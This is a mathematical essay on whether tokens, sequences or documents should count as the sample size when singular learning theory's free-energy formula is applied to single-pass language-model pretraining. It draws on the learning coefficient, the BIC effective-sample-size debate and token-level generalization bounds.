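# What counts as the sample size when a language model is pretrained in a single pass

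## The free-energy formula and how frontier models are pretrained

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about twenty years. Its central result is a formula for how well a model accounts for n observations. The formula trades accuracy against a precisely defined kind of complexity, and their relative weight depends on n.

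Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) later applied the theory to a small language model with about 3 million parameters in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They plotted the theory's complexity measure over training, and most of the stages they identified from the curve coincided with changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour.

In Bayesian statistics, n is the number of independent observations. It is much less clear what n is in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which an optimizer adjusts a language model's weights so that the model predicts text better. It could be the number of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), sequences of tokens, documents or optimizer updates, and some of these counts differ by a factor of millions. To choose among them, we need to know how the theory uses n and what a pretraining run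 consists of.

### Loss, prior and posterior

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. For n observations x₁, …, x_n and a setting w of all the model's weights, the average loss is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(x_i | w).

Logarithms turn products into sums, so n·L_n(w) is the negative log-probability of the whole data set under the weights w. L(w), without the subscript, is the average loss over the distribution that the data come from, which a learner can't access directly.

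Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over weight settings before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each setting by the probability that setting gives to the data, exp(−n·L_n(w)), and rescales the result so that it sums to one. The outcome of Bayesian learning is this whole distribution, called the posterior, in which no single setting has to stand out.

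The rescaling constant turns out to be the interesting quantity. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The integral is the average probability that weights drawn at random from the prior give to all the data. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that the free energy is small when the model, including its prior, predicted the data well. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) rewrites the free energy as n times the average loss under the posterior, plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far the data moved it. A solution that fits the data very well but occupies a tiny region of the prior can therefore have a higher free energy than a mediocre solution that fills a large region.

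### The volume of nearly optimal weights

To measure the size of such a corner, let K(w) be the excess loss, which is L(w) minus the lowest loss the architecture can reach. Let V(ε) be the volume, measured by the prior, of all weights whose excess loss is below ε. The learning coefficient is the rate at which V(ε) shrinks as ε does.

With one weight and K = w², the nearly optimal weights run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. With two weights and K = w₁² + w₂², they fill a disc of area πε. With d weights that all matter in this way, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Statisticians call a model regular when it behaves like this everywhere, meaning that different weights give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around a single best point.

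Levine's example of a model that is not regular has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and excess loss K = a²b². The excess loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross made of the two axes. At ε = 0.0001, the nearly optimal region is a band around the cross with area 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), or about 0.224. The disc of the regular two-weight model has area 0.0003 at the same tolerance, about 700 times less. The leading power of ε in the area is ½ for the band and 1, half the parameter count, for the disc.

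Watanabe proved that this pattern is general. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Regular models have λ = d/2 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give a flatter case still, K = w₁²w₂⁴, with λ = ¼. They also offer a reading in bits: λ is roughly the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small excess loss.

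The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains a rule of thumb for simple landscapes in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the excess loss near the minimum can be written as a sum of squares, the learning coefficient is half the number of squares. A model with ten weights whose loss needs only eight squares has two directions in which the loss doesn't change, so its coefficient is 4 instead of 5. Neural networks have many such directions. For example, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without affecting the output.

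The same exponent makes sense for one region of weights at a time. Restrict the volume to a neighbourhood of one particular solution, and the exponent becomes that solution's local learning coefficient, or LLC. Two solutions in the same network can have very different LLCs, which is what gives the theory something to say about which of them learning arrives at. (In trained networks researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the solution, a procedure that needs a sample size of its own.)

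"Complexity" in this sense depends on the architecture and the data. Lau and colleagues show this with a contrived one-weight model that blends two functions, w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is trivial, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for the trivial function and 1/16 for the lookup table. By this measure the lookup table is simpler, because a wide range of w values reproduces it almost exactly, so λ can't be read as simplicity in any everyday sense.

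### Watanabe's formula

The step from volume to free energy is short. Let w₀ be the best setting of the weights. Relative to w₀, the data multiply the posterior weight of any other setting w by roughly exp(−n·K(w)). A setting whose excess loss is far below 1/n keeps nearly all its weight, and one far above 1/n loses nearly all of it. So the integral inside the free energy is about exp(−n·L_n(w₀)) times V(1/n), the volume of weights within 1/n of the optimum. Put the volume law in for V(1/n) and take the negative logarithm. The result, as Watanabe (2022) states it in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, is

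F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

The first term is the loss of the best weights on the data. The second is a complexity penalty. In a regular model it equals (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters, as in the Bayesian information criterion. The penalty is smaller in a singular model. When the model averages its predictions over the posterior, its expected loss on a new observation is L(w₀) + λ/n, plus smaller terms, where λ is the same coefficient that multiplies log n in the penalty.

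Most discussions keep only the first two terms, which can be a rough approximation. For the cross a²b² at n = 10,000, the exact negative log of the volume, measured as a share of the square, is 2.88. The leading term λ log n gives 4.61, and subtracting log log n, the term people usually drop, brings it down to 2.39. The dropped term is nearly half the size of λ log n. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) similarly warns that the log log n and constant terms can matter when solutions compete, and it treats the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory, not a complete account.

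The formula assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the sample size goes to infinity. It also assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the weights (it has a convergent power series), that the weights lie in a bounded region, and that the prior does not vanish at the best settings. A further condition, relatively finite variance, requires that the variability of the log-likelihood ratio between w₀ and another setting stay within a constant multiple of that setting's excess loss. This condition holds automatically if the model can reproduce the data distribution exactly or if the model is regular. Otherwise it can fail, and Watanabe notes that the free energy then behaves differently. No transformer reproduces the distribution of human text exactly, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for experiments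 on real data.

### The sample size at which a better solution takes over

Each region of the weights has its own free energy, with its own loss and its own LLC, and the posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. Compare a simple solution A with a more accurate and more complex solution B. Write ΔL for B's advantage in loss and Δλ for its extra complexity. To leading order, as Wang and Murfet (2026) set it out in *Patterning*, the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of B is

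n·ΔL − Δλ·log n.

The gain from accuracy grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only like log n. B therefore eventually overtakes A, at the critical sample size where the two are equal. If the losses are exactly equal, B never overtakes A, and the odds in favor of the simpler solution keep growing like n to the power Δλ.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to check this. The network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions look like regular polygons, with one corner for each feature represented. The pentagon ignores one feature and has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is higher because it pins down three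 parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half. With ΔL = 0.02055 and Δλ = 1.5, the two free energies cross where n/log n = 1.5/0.02055, or about 73.

| n | Gain from accuracy, n·ΔL | Cost of complexity, Δλ·log n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| 445 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 600 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 10.4 |

The two leading terms put the critical n at about 445. Chen and colleagues predict a crossing near 600, and when they sampled from the actual posterior, the hexagon took over between 600 and 700. Their version of the formula adds a constant for each region, which absorbs the prior volume and all terms of order log log n or below. A difference of only 2.7 between the constants would move the crossing from 445 to 600. This is good agreement for an asymptotic formula at a few hundred samples, but it also shows that a small constant can shift the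 crossing considerably when the two terms being balanced are each around 10. These results concern the Bayesian posterior. Stochastic gradient descent may not make the same transitions, and Chen and colleagues never saw it go from pentagon to hexagon.

### Four jobs for one number

The symbol n has four different roles in this account. The distinction is used here to test candidates for the sample size. It is not part of Watanabe's theory, which does not need it.

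The sample size n determines how much the evidence counts relative to the prior, because the posterior is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·L_n(w)). At n = 1,000, an average loss lower by 0.01 offsets a prior probability that is lower by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At n = 100, it offsets a factor of less than 3.

The sample size n also sets the resolution of the posterior. Differences in excess loss well below 1/n have almost no effect on it, so the relevant volume is V(1/n). *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the same scale from coding theory. Suppose a sender transmits a data set by first describing a model and then encoding the data with that model's help. A coarser description of the model is shorter but makes the encoded data longer. The total is shortest when the model is described to within an excess loss of order 1/n, because more precision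 would distinguish models that n data points are too few to separate. At that precision, the description's length is λ log n to leading order.

Random error also matters, because the loss on a finite sample differs from the true loss. In Watanabe's treatment, the excess loss measured on n observations equals the true excess loss K minus a fluctuation of typical size √(K/n). With n = 10,000, a setting with K = 0.01 has a fluctuation of about 0.001, so it is easy to distinguish from the optimum. A setting with K = 0.0001 has a fluctuation of about 0.0001, as large as K itself, so it can't be distinguished. The typical fluctuation equals K exactly when K = 1/n, which is also the threshold set by the resolution. The two thresholds match in Bayesian learning because the same n observations determine the posterior and produce the noise.

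Finally, n plays the role of time. As observations accumulate, the posterior moves from simple, inaccurate regions to complex, accurate ones, and each move happens at a critical n. Murfet describes Bayesian learning this way, as a change of opinion about the weights with every new sample. He also makes clear that nobody has rigorously justified the guess that a training run follows the same sequence, with the number of examples seen so far in place of n.

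For a Bayesian learner with n independent observations, the same number fills all four roles. In pretraining, a candidate for n might fill one role well and fail in another.

Bayesian statistics already has a case in which the weight of the evidence and the resolution can change while the random error stays the same. Many calculations multiply the loss by an extra factor β, the inverse temperature, so that the posterior becomes proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nβ·L_n(w)). At β = 0 the posterior is the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on the best-fitting weights. For a given loss function, n and β matter only through their product. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a derivation in which the volume factor n^(−λ) becomes (nβ)^(−λ). Doubling β therefore has the same effect as doubling n on the weight of the evidence and on the resolution. It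 doesn't change the random error, which depends on how many observations were used to compute the loss.

So multiplying the loss by a constant changes the effective sample size, and such constants are easy to overlook. For the polygon network, Chen and colleagues' probability model has a factor of one half in front of the squared error, but the loss they tabulate omits it. Restoring it moves the two-term crossing from about 445 to about 1,010. The same question comes up for language models, where one can sum the loss over a sequence or average it over the sequence's tokens. These two conventions differ by a factor of thousands.

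### A pretraining run in figures

Companies with the strongest models publish little about how they trained them, so usable figures come mostly from open models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The developers trained it from random weights on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science.

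Pretraining repeats a procedure called an optimizer step. In each step, the optimizer takes a batch of sequences, computes the loss on every next-token prediction, finds the direction in weight space that would lower that loss, and moves the weights a small distance in that direction. The learning rate scales the size of the move. Instella-MoE's pretraining run used sequences of 4,096 tokens and batches of 4,096 sequences, so each step consumed about 16.8 million tokens. The whole run works out to about 1.73 billion sequences and 423,000 steps.

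The learning rate followed a warmup-stable-decay schedule. It rose to its peak of 0.0004 over the first 2,000 steps (less than half a percent of the run), stayed there for most of training, and fell to a tenth of the peak in the final phase. This schedule is common, and the experiments in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) also end with a decay to 10% of the peak, over roughly the last tenth of the steps. Instella-MoE's loss dropped sharply at first and then declined steadily to about 1.7. In natural logarithms, that corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 18% on the correct next token.

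The second stage, mid-training, used about 100 billion more tokens, with a smaller batch of 1,024 sequences, a lower peak learning rate and three variants of the data mixture. This added only 1.4% to the first stage's token count, but a single pass at that batch size takes about 24,000 steps, or 5.6% of the number in the first stage.

The number of passes a run makes through its data is harder to establish than its token count. Developers usually make close to one pass through large web corpora, so most tokens appear only once, but developers may repeat smaller, higher-quality sources several times.

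Round numbers make it easier to compare candidates for n, so the following chapters use a hypothetical run, larger than Instella-MoE's. It processes 15 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens, with 16 million tokens in each step.

| | Instella-MoE, pretraining | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 7.1 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per sequence | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Tokens per step | 16.8 million | 16 million |
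| Sequences | 1.73 billion | 1.83 billion |
| Optimizer steps | 423,000 | 940,000 |

The example run has about twice as many tokens and steps as the other run, but almost the same number of sequences. Taking n to be the number of sequences therefore implies that the two runs saw nearly equal amounts of data.

### Where the run departs from the theory

A posterior scores every weight setting on all n observations, weighted equally, through the term n·L_n(w). An optimizer making a single pass never computes this term. It processes each batch once, updates the weights, and discards the batch. The batch's influence remains only in the weights and the optimizer's running averages, and how much of it lasts depends on the learning rate at that step and on the rest of training.

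Training in a single pass also changes the nature of the random error. If the batches are independent draws from one distribution, each batch is new to the model, so the direction the optimizer computes from it is on average the right one for lowering the true loss L, rather than the loss L_n on a fixed sample. Noise still affects each weight update, but the model has no fixed sample to overfit. In the Bayesian theory, the noise is instead in a single fixed loss landscape shared by the whole posterior. Levine's survey states more generally that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for stochastic gradient descent.

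The formula assumes one fixed data distribution, but the mixture of data can change during a run, as it did between Instella-MoE's two stages. A new mixture changes the count of relevant observations, moves the minimum of the loss, and changes the complexity of the solutions, since the LLC of each solution depends on the data distribution. Wang and Murfet use this dependence when they reweight the training data of small models to raise the LLC of a solution they do not want. The formula also leaves out the order of the data, because the probability that given weights assign to a data set is a product over observations, which is the same in any order. In a Bayesian posterior, Instella-MoE's 100 billion mid-training tokens would count as 1.4% of the evidence whether they came first or last. The developers put them last, which would be pointless if order made no difference to the optimizer.

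Watanabe's formula describes what happens near a minimum of the loss as n goes to infinity. But a pretraining run stops when the planned tokens run out, and Instella-MoE's loss was still falling near the end of its run. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with the LLC, which is strictly defined only at a minimum, though in practice they obtained stable estimates throughout training.

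Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the token budget determines when the learning rate starts to decay as well as when training stops. To imitate runs of different lengths, the mixture-of-experts experiments save copies of a model during the constant-learning-rate phase and then continue training each copy with a decaying learning rate. The finished model usually has a noticeably lower loss than the saved copy. A model that has seen 3 trillion tokens halfway through a longer run is therefore not the model that a 3-trillion-token run would produce.

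## Tokens, sequences or documents as the unit of observation

To apply Watanabe's formula to a pretraining run, one has to decide whether an observation is a token, a sequence or a document.

If the unit is the token, each observation is one prediction, made up of a context and the token that follows it. These observations are not independent, because each context contains the target tokens of earlier predictions in the same sequence.

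A sequence is the fixed-length block of tokens that the model processes at once, 8,192 tokens in the example run. Tokens within a block can depend on each other, since the whole block is one observation. But the blocks must still be independent of each other, and two blocks from the same novel are dependent.

A document is a web page, a book or a file of source code. Of the three units, documents come closest to being independent, though some are copies of others. Their lengths vary enormously, but a recipe and a novel each count as one observation.

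| Unit | Count in the example run | log n | What has to be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 15 trillion | 30.3 | Every pair of context and next token |
| Document (assuming 1,000 tokens on average) | 15 billion | 23.4 | Every document |
| Sequence | 1.83 billion | 21.3 | Every block of 8,192 tokens |

The table lists more documents than sequences because about eight documents of that average length fit into one block. The counts differ by a factor of up to 8,192, but their natural logarithms differ by at most about 9.

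### What the singular learning theory papers do

Urdshals and colleagues prove their coding theorem for n symbols drawn independently. But they also write a language model's probability for a text as a product of next-token predictions, each conditional on all the tokens before it. These two descriptions are inconsistent, and in an appendix they call the independence assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. Versions of the theory exist for dependent data, such as data from Markov processes, but they usually require ergodicity, which means roughly that averages along one long stream of data converge to the averages of the whole distribution. Urdshals and colleagues think natural language probably violates this requirement.

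They get around this by treating each chunk of text the length of the context window as a single data point. This describes many data-loading programs reasonably well, since they feed in chunks as if they were independent, but it describes the internet poorly. By their own account, the theory then covers how well a model compresses chunks of text, but not how it continues a long prompt or what later training adds. They leave open whether the loss and the LLC would be the same without the assumption.

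Hoogland and colleagues also count contexts. Their loss averages over n contexts and over every position within each context. Strictly speaking, this is not the log-likelihood of independent observations, because one context supplies many predictions from overlapping stretches of text. In an appendix, they show how to build a loss that is such a log-likelihood by picking a context length at random, drawing a context of that length, and making a single prediction at the end of it. The two losses have the same expected value and differ only on a finite sample.

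They then estimated LLCs with both losses at several checkpoints of a small transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its context. The checkpoints had the same order of complexity with both losses, and the estimates were nearly identical except at the last checkpoint, where the overlapping loss gave a higher value. This is reassuring for anyone who uses the LLC to compare checkpoints, but it doesn't help with the choice of n, because both losses are averages per prediction and the comparison never changes the factor that multiplies them.

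### Regrouping the same tokens

Suppose a data set has n tokens, in sequences of T tokens each. By the chain rule of probability, the negative log-probability of a sequence is the sum of its T next-token losses. Adding up over the n/T sequences therefore gives the same total as adding up over the n tokens:

(n/T) · L_seq(w) = n · L_tok(w), because L_seq(w) = T · L_tok(w).

The data enter the free energy only through this total, so the free energy is the same number whichever unit we pick. (This holds as long as the model sees the same context for each token. Cutting the text at different places would change the predictions themselves.)

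But the penalty term in Watanabe's formula does change. It is λ log n when the unit is a token and λ log(n/T) when the unit is a sequence of T tokens, which is smaller by λ log T. When T is 8,192, the difference is about 9λ, or 30% of the penalty in the example run.

The coefficient λ itself is the same in both cases. Multiplying the excess loss by T stretches the scale on which we measure it, and that leaves the exponent of the volume law alone. It changes the constant in front:

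V_seq(ε) = V_tok(ε/T) ≈ c · T^(−λ) · ε^λ, leaving out the log factor.

The negative logarithm of that constant is larger by λ log T, which is exactly the missing term. The sequence and token versions pick out the same weight settings, because a loss per sequence within T/n of the best is the same as a loss per token within 1/n of the best.

In a regular model, we can write the constant out in full. The usual tool is Laplace's approximation, which replaces the log-likelihood near its peak with a parabola. In the form that the statistician James Berger gives in *Lecture 7* (2012), with the signs turned round to make it a free energy, it reads

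F_n ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det I − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ).

Here ŵ is the best-fitting setting of the d weights, and I is the Fisher information of one observation, a d-by-d matrix that measures how much a single observation constrains the weights.

If the model is correct, a sequence of T tokens holds T times the information of its average token, even though the tokens depend on each other. The gradient of the loss on each token averages to zero given the tokens before it, so the gradients on different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add. Multiplying the d-by-d information matrix I by T multiplies its determinant by T^d, so ½ log det I rises by (d/2) log T. This offsets the decrease in the log n term from counting sequences instead of tokens.

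For example, if a model has one weight and is trained on a million tokens in sequences of 1,000, counting tokens gives a penalty of ½ log 1,000,000 = 6.91. Counting sequences gives ½ log 1,000 = 3.45, and the information matrix adds another 3.45.

So the choice of unit doesn't change the free energy, but it does change an approximation that stops after λ log n. The difference is a constant, λ log T, which is still nearly a third of λ log n when T = 8,192 and n = 15 trillion. Statisticians usually drop such constants because they matter less as n grows.

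### A loss per token times a count of sequences

A worse mistake is to use different units for the loss and the sample size. A loss per token should be multiplied by the number of tokens, and a loss per sequence by the number of sequences. Training software normally reports the loss per token, while a paper may define n as the number of sequences. Multiplying the two shrinks the evidence by a factor of T, the number of tokens per sequence, just as an inverse temperature of 1/T would.

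Suppose a data set has a million sequences of 1,024 tokens. Suppose also that a complex solution has a loss 0.00001 nats per token lower than a simple one (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms), and that its LLC is higher by 10.

| Bookkeeping | Gain from accuracy | Cost of complexity, Δλ·log n | Data needed for the complex solution to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, count of tokens | 10,240 | 207 | 17 million tokens |
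| Loss per sequence, count of sequences | 10,240 | 138 | 9 million tokens |
| Loss per token, count of sequences | 10 | 138 | 17 billion tokens |

The complex solution wins easily in both consistent rows. Their estimates of when it took over differ by less than a factor of two, and including the constant terms would remove that difference. The mixed row gives the wrong winner and puts the takeover too late by a factor of 1,024.

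In the construction with random context lengths, each context supplies a single prediction, so it is correct to multiply the loss per prediction by the number of contexts. That learner would use one prediction from each sequence and discard the other thousand or so, which no pretraining run does.

### Correlated tokens and a wrong model

Information added up neatly across tokens because we assumed that the model was correct. When it is wrong, its gradients on different tokens of a sequence can be correlated, and then we need to keep two matrices apart. Let H be the curvature of the expected loss per token. Let J be the variance of the gradient per token, including the covariances between tokens in the same sequence. Over repeated samples of the data, the best-fitting weights scatter with variance

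H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals H and the variance reduces to H⁻¹/n. The Bayesian posterior of a regular model has variance H⁻¹/n whether or not the model is correct, since its width depends only on the curvature of the loss. When J is larger than H, the posterior is too narrow.

Here is a small case. A very crude model predicts the word "court" with the same probability at every position, whatever the context. The word makes up 1% of all tokens, but legal documents are full of it and recipes never use it. The data are 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, and the occurrences at any two positions in the same sequence have a correlation of ρ = 0.01. For T equally correlated observations, Berger's lecture gives an effective sample size of

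T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ),

which is 91 for a sequence of 1,000 tokens. The million tokens are therefore worth about 91,000 independent ones. The posterior for the word's frequency has a standard deviation of 0.0001, while the estimate really scatters by about 0.00033. Longer sequences hardly help: one of 8,192 tokens is worth 99 independent tokens, and no length gets past 1/ρ = 100.

A better model would use "plaintiff" in the first paragraph to raise its probability for "court" from then on. Its remaining errors would be harder to predict from one another, and its effective sample size would be closer to the full million. Dependence between tokens therefore reduces the effective sample size only when the model fails to account for it and leaves a pattern in its errors. The effective sample size depends on both the model and the data set, and it probably rises during training as the model learns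 to use more of its context.

Putting the number of sequences into log n to account for correlation makes things worse. Suppose one model fixes the frequency of "court" at its true value of 1% and another estimates it from the data. The extra parameter is useless here, so a good criterion should reject it. To leading order, the free energy favors including it if it improves the log-likelihood by more than ½ log n.

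- If the tokens were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 5,000 data sets.
- With the correlation, and n = 1,000,000, it happens in 26% of them.
- With the correlation, and n = 1,000 sequences in the penalty, it happens in 43%, because the penalty has halved and the noise hasn't changed.
- If we divide the log-likelihood by 11, the factor by which correlation inflates its noise, and use 91,000 in the penalty, it happens in fewer than 0.1%.

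The weight of the evidence needs correcting first, then the logarithm. Without that correction, n has different values in two of its roles in this model. The posterior has the resolution given by a million tokens, but the random error is as large as it would be with 91,000 independent tokens.

### The older argument over n in the Bayesian information criterion

Statisticians debated what counts as n long before language models, in connection with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is twice the first two terms of a regular model's free energy, so its penalty is d log n. *The Effective Sample Size* (Berger, Bayarri and Pericchi, 2014) points out that n is well defined when the data are independent single numbers, but not when each observation is a vector or the observations depend on one another. Both problems apply to a sequence of tokens, which is a vector whose entries depend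 on one another.

Gideon Schwarz derived the Bayesian information criterion in 1978 for n independent vectors of p numbers each. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)*, describe it as a common mistake to replace n, the count of vectors, with np, the count of numbers. This seems to favor counting sequences rather than tokens, but their next example shows that the right count can differ between parameters of the same model. The example has p groups of r measurements, with a separate mean for each group and one variance shared by all of them. The information about each mean grows with r, while the information about the variance grows with pr because every measurement helps to estimate it.

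In models of nested data, such as students within schools, the sample size can also depend on the kind of parameter. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) cites a version of the BIC by Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat that uses the number of clusters as the sample size for random effects, which vary from cluster to cluster, and the total number of observations for fixed effects, which are the same in every cluster.

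A language model plausibly has weights of both sorts. A weight that encodes the share of documents about law would get roughly one observation per document, because a few sentences are enough to tell whether a document is legal and the rest adds almost nothing on that point. A weight that encodes how to spell a common word would get information from a large share of the tokens. In the example run, log n would be about 23 for the legal weight and close to 30 for the spelling weight. This is consistent with the regrouping argument, because one can still count tokens for both weights. Each token then carries only about a thousandth as much information about the legal weight as a whole document does, and the constant term has to make up a large difference.

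Observations can also differ in how much information they carry. If half of n observations have a noise variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 1,000, Bayarri and colleagues put the effective sample size at about n/2. They also discuss a counterexample by David Findley, in which observation i equals θ/√i plus noise of variance 1. The question is whether θ is zero. The signal fades as i increases, so the information about θ grows only like log n. Including θ raises the log-likelihood by about ½θ² log n, while the BIC's penalty is ½ log n. If θ is between −1 and 1 but not zero, the BIC therefore settles on the wrong answer, θ = 0, however much data there is. Berger's definition of effective sample size for linear models gives about log n here, and using it removes the inconsistency.

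Bayarri and colleagues replace d log n with the sum of log(1 + n_j) over all parameters, where n_j is the effective sample size for parameter j. They acknowledge that finding the n_j is the hard part. For nonlinear models, they suggest dividing the square of the total information about a parameter by the sum of the squares of the information from each observation. They offer this only as a starting point, because it doesn't always agree with their definition for linear models.

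The most useful contribution to the question of whether to count tokens or sequences comes from medical statistics. In a survival study, some patients are still alive when the study ends, so their survival times are censored, meaning we know only their minimum length. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Censored Survival Models* (Volinsky and Raftery, 2000) proposes using the number of deaths instead of the number of patients in the BIC's penalty. This came closer to the exact Bayesian answer in a simple model and improved predictions of stroke risk in data from the Cardiovascular Health Study.

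They justify the change by its effect on the prior. The BIC closely approximates the Bayesian answer under a unit-information prior, which holds as much information as a single observation. Changing what counts as an observation therefore changes the prior that the criterion implies. They argue that using the number of deaths as the sample size corresponds to a more realistic prior.

The same reasoning applies to a regular model of text. If we write (d/2) log n with n as the number of tokens and drop the constant, we implicitly assume a prior that contains one token's worth of information. If n is the number of sequences, the implicit prior contains one sequence's worth. For sequences of 8,192 tokens, that makes it narrower by a factor of √8,192, about 90, in every direction. So people who disagree about whether to count tokens or sequences in the shortened formula are disagreeing about the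 width of the prior. They could settle this by writing down the prior and keeping the constant. Bayarri and colleagues caution that the version of this prior that reproduces the BIC exactly is centred on the best-fitting parameters, so it uses the data twice, and they don't regard it as a real prior.

The documentation of flexsurv, a software package for survival models, says there is no "official" definition of the sample size for censored data. The package uses the number of individuals by default.

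### Guarantees that count documents or tokens

Another line of research had to choose a unit because a theorem required it. A generalization bound is a guarantee that a model's expected loss on new data exceeds its loss on the training data by at most some amount. In the simplest version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

R · √((log 1/P + log 1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of independent observations, R is the range of values that the loss can take, and P is the probability that a prior gave to the trained model before it saw the data. The prior favours models with short descriptions, so log 1/P is roughly the model's size after compression. Here m does only one of the jobs of n, which is to limit the random error.

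Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) took the document as the unit in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They also considered chunks as long as the context window, but chunks from one document are not independent draws from the source of the text. Chunks drawn at random from a fixed data set are independent, but the guarantee then applies to that data set rather than to new text.

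When documents are the unit of observation, m is small next to the size of the model. For GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, trained on a corpus of 9 billion tokens, the bound on the loss was 70.76 bits per token. Guessing at random among all the tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so the bound was uninformative. Training heavily compressed versions of the model gave meaningful bounds, the best of which was 12.12 bits. The model with that bound had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text, against 4.35 for the ordinary model, and often wrote ungrammatically. The method also gave meaningful bounds, near 12 bits, for compressed models of up to 849 million parameters.

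Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) then moved to tokens in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Because tokens are dependent, the paper uses the difference between each token's loss and the loss expected given the context before it. These differences average to zero whatever came earlier, so their running sum is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale can drift, and the limit is much the same as for independent terms. So m becomes the number of tokens, with no assumption that they are independent. This is close to the argument that information adds up in a correct model, but here the differences average to zero under the true distribution of the text by construction, so the model does not have to be correct.

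For GPT-2 small on the same corpus, compressed only by storing its trained weights with fewer bits, the bound fell substantially, to 7.61 bits. The change of unit is not the only cause, since the two papers also used different methods to compress and smooth the model. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, evaluated on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens with weights stored in 2 bits each, the bounds were 4.28 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Random guessing would give 14.97 bits.

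A rough calculation shows how much the unit matters. Seventy billion weights at 2 bits each take 140 billion bits, or 97 billion nats. With m = 1.2 trillion tokens and a loss range of 15 bits, the bound on the generalization gap is about 3 bits. If the same data were counted as documents of 1,000 tokens each, m would be 1.2 billion and the bound would be about 95 bits.

The drawback is that the theorem's guarantee covers the average loss over contexts that occur in the data, with only the next token resampled. It doesn't cover new contexts, so if the data contained no legal documents, the guarantee would not apply to the model's loss on them.

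Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that the bounded quantity is still informative, because the next token is often hard to predict even from a context the model has seen, so a model can't do well on new tokens by memorizing old ones. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. I would not rely on that correlation, because larger GPT-2 models are better at nearly everything, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate with accuracy.

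Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) later tightened this guarantee in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, using an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. When it varies little, the bound on the gap is proportional to the model's compressed size divided by the number of tokens, rather than to the square root of that ratio. The excess loss of a Bayesian learner, λ/n, has the same form. For a typical model with one parameter per 20 tokens, stored at 3 bits per parameter, they calculate a bound of about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of around 2. The guarantee still covers only contexts in the data.

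To cover new contexts, one has to assume something about how quickly the influence of earlier text fades. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, assume that each sequence comes from a process with a finite memory. Their bound holds for entirely new sequences and contains the total number of tokens divided by a mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the process's starting point hardly matters. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) has a mixing time in the same place in its bound.

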